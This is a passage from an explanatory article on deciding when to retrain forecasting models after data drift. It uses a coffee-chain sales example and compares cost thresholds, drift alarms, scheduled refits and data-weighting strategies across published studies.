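How high this chance must be to justify a refit now depends on whether the chain already has one scheduled. If a refit is due next month anyway, an extra one now saves only one month's loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance times $1,500 exceeds $1,000, which requires a chance above 67%. If no refit is due, a chain that waits and finds that the break was real loses $1,500 and still has to pay $1,000 for the refit. The expected cost of waiting is then the chance times $2,500, and the threshold drops to 40%.

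| False alarms, share of months without a break | Chance that an alarm is genuine | If a refit is due next month | If no refit is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | wait | wait |
| 5% | 46% | wait | refit |
| 2% | 68% | refit | refit |

Outside information also raises the chance that an alarm is genuine. If the chain has heard that a rival may have opened and thinks this is 50% likely, an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate is 89% likely to be genuine.

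*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) argues for a threshold of this kind, the cost of a needless refit divided by the cost of keeping a stale model, but does not test it. The formula gives the 67% above. The formula works only if the cost of staleness covers the whole time the model would stay stale. At a loss of $500 a month, a chain that counted one month at a time would never refit, even though a lasting break would cost it more than $1,000 soon after the second month.

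The saving also depends on which data go into the refit. Ten weeks after a fall of 20 packs, refitting on all 100 weeks removes only 18% of the frozen forecast's excess MSFE, while refitting on the last ten weeks removes 90%. If money lost is proportional to the excess, the first refit saves the chain $270 a month and the second saves $1,350, and each costs $1,000. After a fall of 5 packs, the frozen forecast has an MSFE of 425 and the average of the last ten weeks has one of 440, so refitting on the new weeks alone would make the forecast worse.

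### Estimating what a refit would gain

In practice the chain has to estimate its monthly loss. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, do this with a method called CARA. It averages the model's errors on the newest data, giving more weight to examples that resemble the cases the model now has to predict. It then subtracts the same weighted average for the training data to get the staleness cost.

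One version of CARA refits when the staleness cost passes a threshold, another refits when the total staleness cost since the last refit passes a threshold, and a third refits at a fixed interval. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost on past data. The table shows how far the cost of some policies exceeds that of the best schedule in hindsight, averaged over a range of refit costs. All three datasets involve classification, such as predicting whether a flight will be late, so they are indirect evidence about forecasting.

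| Policy | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, tuned threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, tuned interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Refit when staleness cost exceeds refit cost | 11% | 9% | 26% |
| ADWIN alarm | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Never refit | 17% | 141% | 189% |

The untuned comparison of the two costs did almost as well as the tuned threshold, except on some of the simulated data, where it did much worse. The alarm had a high total cost largely because it doesn't take the cost of a refit into account. On electricity prices it triggered 20 refits, against an average of 2.4 for the tuned threshold. In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's results, CARA's advantage was in total cost. ADWIN was at least as accurate as every version of CARA on all three datasets, although they write that CARA was also more accurate than the alarms.

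CARA measures how much worse the present model has become, which is not the same as how much better a new one would be. When cafés start buying in bulk and the noise doubles, the staleness cost rises, but no refit can bring it down. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore forecast the performance of both models:

1. They train a model on each of a handful of past datasets and test it on every later one.
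2. A small regression learns to predict the error from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted.
3. The regression forecasts the errors of the present model and of models that do not exist yet, with a range of uncertainty for each.
4. The method adds up the future costs with and without a refit now, and refits if the 95th percentile of the total is lower with one.

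The total cost is α times the number of refits, plus the error rate of the model in use summed over all periods. Here α is the cost of one refit divided by the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong.

This method had the lowest total cost on six of seven classification datasets, and CARA had the lowest on flight delays. On electricity prices, with the refit cost set low, this method refitted 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while threshold CARA refitted 0.3 times and reached 66%. The best schedule in hindsight used 5.6 refits and reached 83%, so there was still considerable room for improvement.

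Regol and colleagues also prove that over *T* periods the best schedule has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) refits, where *L* is the most that training one period later can change the error. Suppose each month of ageing adds at most $20 to the coffee model's monthly loss, and a refit costs α = $1,000. The limit is then four refits a year. But a direct calculation shows that no refit pays for itself that year, because a refit in month *t* saves at most $20 × *t* in each of the remaining 13 − *t* months, or at most $840 in total. For slow drift, the direct calculation is easier than using a detector and probably more useful.

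### Measuring staleness with a shadow model

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) measures a deployed model's staleness without waiting for its errors to accumulate. A "shadow" copy of the model learns from every new batch of data while the deployed copy stays frozen. Both copies are Bayesian, so each holds a probability distribution over the parameters. The learning debt is the divergence between these two distributions. It grows even in stable conditions because the shadow keeps learning, so Katz subtracts the growth that is normal for a model of that age.

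The evidence comes from a simulation of a regression with one predictor over 200 periods, covering 72 combinations of type of change, frequency of change and refit cost. Refitting when the debt passed a tuned threshold cost less than following a tuned calendar schedule in all 72 combinations, by 32% on average. It cost less than using a tuned CUSUM alarm in 58, by only 2.5% on average. When Katz greatly reduced the refit cost, the CUSUM alarm had the lower cost in 46 of the 72.

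The retraining schedule may have been a weak baseline. In runs where the data did not change, it refitted the model 47 times on average, and its cost was three times that of never refitting. A schedule tuned to stable data should not do this.

Katz also tried the explicit cost rule, refitting when the expected loss over the next period exceeded the cost of a refit. It did worse than CUSUM in 66 of the 72 combinations, probably because it ignores the money a break goes on costing after that period, as in the $500 example.

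An appendix describes booking data from Airbnb, where Katz works. A change in payment policy on 26 January 2024 altered how far ahead guests booked, and the debt rule called for a refit on 8 March, 16 weeks before the next scheduled one. Airbnb has not released the data, which contain only one such change.

A shadow model lets the chain compare a frozen copy with a refitted one on live data, as the back-test did on past data, even if both are ordinary models. It also helps to measure errors separately for different circumstances, such as weeks with and without promotions. Katz gives the example of a 20% discount that used to multiply demand by 2.5 and now multiplies it by 1.6 because a competitor discounts too. Total sales may look stable while the model forecasts too much in promotion weeks and too little in the others.

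### Alarms against schedules

In the most direct comparison on forecasts, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used ING's 16 series to compare monthly refits with refits triggered by a detector called FEDD. FEDD computes eight features, such as variance and autocorrelation, for an eight-week reference window and for the latest two weeks, and raises an alarm when the two sets of features differ too much.

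The alarm required between half and two thirds fewer refits than the monthly schedule. Monthly refits were more accurate on eight series and the alarm on seven, with one tie. Errors under the alarm were 0.8% higher on average, but 0.9% lower on the 14 series other than Machine 3's. After each alarm, FEDD stops checking for changes until it has a new reference window, and Machine 3's load changed again during that pause. The first refit also came too early to include much of the changed data. A monthly schedule has neither problem. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest scheduled refits for series like Machine 3's and alarms for the rest.

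FEDD would be a poor choice for the coffee shop. None of its eight features measures the level of a series, so once the two-week window had passed the break, sales of 80 packs with the usual noise would look normal.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) is less favourable to alarms. It reports 3,933 runs of a linear classifier on simulated data and on data about network intrusions and loan defaults. Each policy could use at most 5, 10 or 20 refits per run, and each new model took effect after a delay. When the model stayed frozen between refits, a plain schedule beat both an error-threshold alarm and ADWIN after abrupt and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the simulated data. Alarms did better only when two regimes alternated.

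The error threshold used most of its refits on noise before anything had changed, and ADWIN missed gradual drift. Even an alarm that works quickly may do worse than a schedule, because it triggers a refit while most of the recent data still come from the old regime, whereas a schedule keeps refitting as new data arrive. When the classifier also learned from every observation, the choice of policy made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. But that classifier received the correct answers immediately, which a thirteen-week forecaster doesn't.

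Results were similar in forecasting tests, but the gaps were much smaller. Kwak and colleagues adapted two methods, CARA and the one from Regol and colleagues, to their eight standard datasets and found that neither consistently beat simpler policies. With DLinear, scheduled refits had lower errors than CARA on six of the eight datasets and lower errors than ADWIN on seven. On exchange rates, Regol and colleagues' method never refitted the model, so it missed the 12% improvement that scheduled refits achieved.

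Kwak and colleagues' own trigger, PILOT, had the best average rank with all three forecasting models. It is a small network that predicts whether a frozen model's average error will be higher over the next 48 hours than over the last 48. It triggers a refit when its score is more than one standard deviation above the score's running average. Its margin over a schedule was small. On exchange rates, PILOT's error was about 1% lower than the schedule's, and it used 23 refits where the schedule used seven.

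A score compared with its own history will also cross the alarm threshold fairly often when the data haven't changed. On electricity-use data, PILOT triggered about 32 refits and lowered DLinear's error by less than 0.1%. The network learns to predict rising errors rather than the benefit of a refit, so noisier data could also trigger refits.

#### Cheaper repairs

Some changes in the data don't require refitting the model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies for predicting defaults on 1.35 million loans, year by year from 2010 to 2018. Recalibration corrects the model's predicted probabilities without changing the model, much as a bias correction shifts a sales forecast. The ranking score is the probability that the model rates a loan that defaulted as riskier than one that didn't, so a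 score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Policy | Refits | Recalibrations | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0 | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0 | 9 | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Refit every year on the last three years | 9 | 0 | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| Act on an alarm | 1 | 2 | 0.641 | 0.032 |

Yearly recalibration fixed the probabilities about as well as yearly refits did, but it could not improve the ranking. The alarm policy, with one refit, got about 60% of the improvement in ranking that nine refits gave. That result overstates the alarm's benefit, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years. They also report that the alarm gave the steadiest performance from year to year, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The yearly refits also seem to have had an unfair advantage, because they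 used the final outcomes of loans issued only the year before, and a real lender would not yet have known many of those outcomes.

### Refits that drop or discount the old data

Pawar, Hollweg and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection*, trained only on data after the last changepoint that PELT found. They forecast an artificial interest rate and the hourly electricity use of a California office building from 2018 to 2020. Mean absolute error was 27% lower for the building and 44% lower for the artificial series than with a network trained on the full history. The abstract, however, gives the 44% as the result for the real data.

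The experiment compares two estimation windows. The paper presents it as a test of retraining, but both networks had training data up to the same date. The result supports dropping old data in one building over one test period. The paper also reports a 68% reduction for a linear model on the building, but that model received extra inputs, including lagged values, when it was refitted. PELT searched the inputs and also flagged seasonal changes, so in other data the method could discard last winter's data just before the next winter.

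Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2024) used a gentler remedy in an older study, *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms*, first circulated in 2023. They forecast hourly parcel deliveries in 294 areas of the UK between 2019 and 2021, and ran PELT on each area's daily forecast errors to detect breaks. After a break, they averaged a forecast from the full history with one from the data since the break. The table shows how much this lowered the one-day-ahead percentage error of three standard methods.

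| Method | Before April 2020 | From April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| LSTM network, refitted monthly | 4.2% | 12.3% |

Hu and colleagues tried other mixes with their own regression model, which they re-estimated every night. Putting more weight on the full history worked better in the calm period, and putting less weight on it worked better during the pandemic. The equal mix was the most stable across both periods. Replacing PELT with any of eight other detectors made no significant difference.

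Giving equal weight to the forecast from all the weeks and the forecast from the new weeks alone helps protect the coffee shop against large errors, without requiring it to estimate the size of the break. Ten weeks after a 20-pack fall, the combined forecast has an MSFE of 494, compared with 728 for the forecast from all the weeks and 440 for the forecast from the new weeks. After a 5-pack fall, its MSFE is 418, lower than that of either forecast alone.

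### Timing and weights together

No published test seems to compare several weighting schemes at several retraining intervals. In the delivery study, the LSTM was refitted monthly and gained the most from break handling. This may mean that reweighting matters more when refits are rare, but the gain may equally be due to the network itself.

The coffee example can at least show what such a test might find. The next table gives the average MSFE of one-week forecasts over the first year after the 20-pack fall. The alarm goes off after eight weeks, which is the average delay for the CUSUM with a threshold of 80 packs, and the chain dates the break correctly. When the chain refits weekly, it gives all weeks equal weight until the alarm.

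| When the chain refits | All weeks equally | Equal mix | Only weeks since the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks | 689 | 553 | 515 |
| Once, on the alarm | 751 | 547 | 505 |
| On the alarm and every 13 weeks after it | 685 | 525 | 483 |
| Every week | 659 | 513 | 473 |

Here too, changing which data the chain is fitted to helps far more than changing when it is refitted. An alarm followed by a single refit on the whole record is the worst policy in the table, because it detects the break but then averages the data from before and after it. Once the chain drops the old weeks, the alarm plus a quarterly schedule comes within about 2% of weekly refits.

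A schedule works better than an alarm when breaks are small. The same CUSUM takes 77 weeks on average to detect a 5-pack fall, so a chain that relied on it would usually do nothing all year and have an MSFE of 429. Weekly refits on all the data would reduce that to about 420. A false alarm makes forecasts worse if the chain responds by dropping data. When there is no break, an average of the last eight weeks has an MSFE of 450, compared with 404 for an average of the whole record. This is a good reason to let an alarm trigger a refit with mixed weights, and to discard the old data only when the evidence is strong or the cause is known.

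These figures leave out seasons, predictors and correlated noise, so the chain should repeat the comparison on its own records. The result can also depend on how the back-test weights past periods. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) reports a simulation in which equal weighting led to the choice of the worst of four configurations once the record was long, while favouring recent periods avoided this. That finding applies when conditions keep moving away from the past. If old regimes return, the periods that resemble the coming one should count most.

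### A first choice for each situation

The table assumes weekly or monthly data and a chain that tracks signed one-step errors. The entries for recurring regimes and temporary disruptions have the least supporting evidence.

| Situation | First choice | Fallback | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | Refit monthly or less often, on all data with equal weights | Freeze the parameters and keep the inputs fresh | Recent errors mostly have the same sign, or coverage falls below target |
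| Gradual drift | Refit on a schedule, with exponential weights | Average forecasts from several window lengths | Errors keep one sign (the model needs a trend), or forecasts jump at each refit |
| One large, old break | Refit on a schedule, using only data since the break | Mix full-history and post-break forecasts equally | Forecasts miss seasonal peaks that only the old data contain |
| Large, recent break | Correct the forecasts at once, then refit repeatedly with little weight on old data | Use robust weights limited to recent break dates | Errors keep their old sign several weeks after a refit |
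| Small, recent break | Keep all the data, with robust weights | Borrow an estimate of the change from similar series | The average recent error moves more than two standard errors from zero |
| Temporary disruption | Adjust the forecast for the expected duration, and give those weeks little weight in later refits | Apply a partial bias correction with an end date | Errors persist after the expected end, or change sign when conditions return to normal |
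| Recurring regimes | Keep data from every regime, and give most weight to those like the coming period | Refit often and mix long-memory and short-memory forecasts | Errors jump each time the regime switches |
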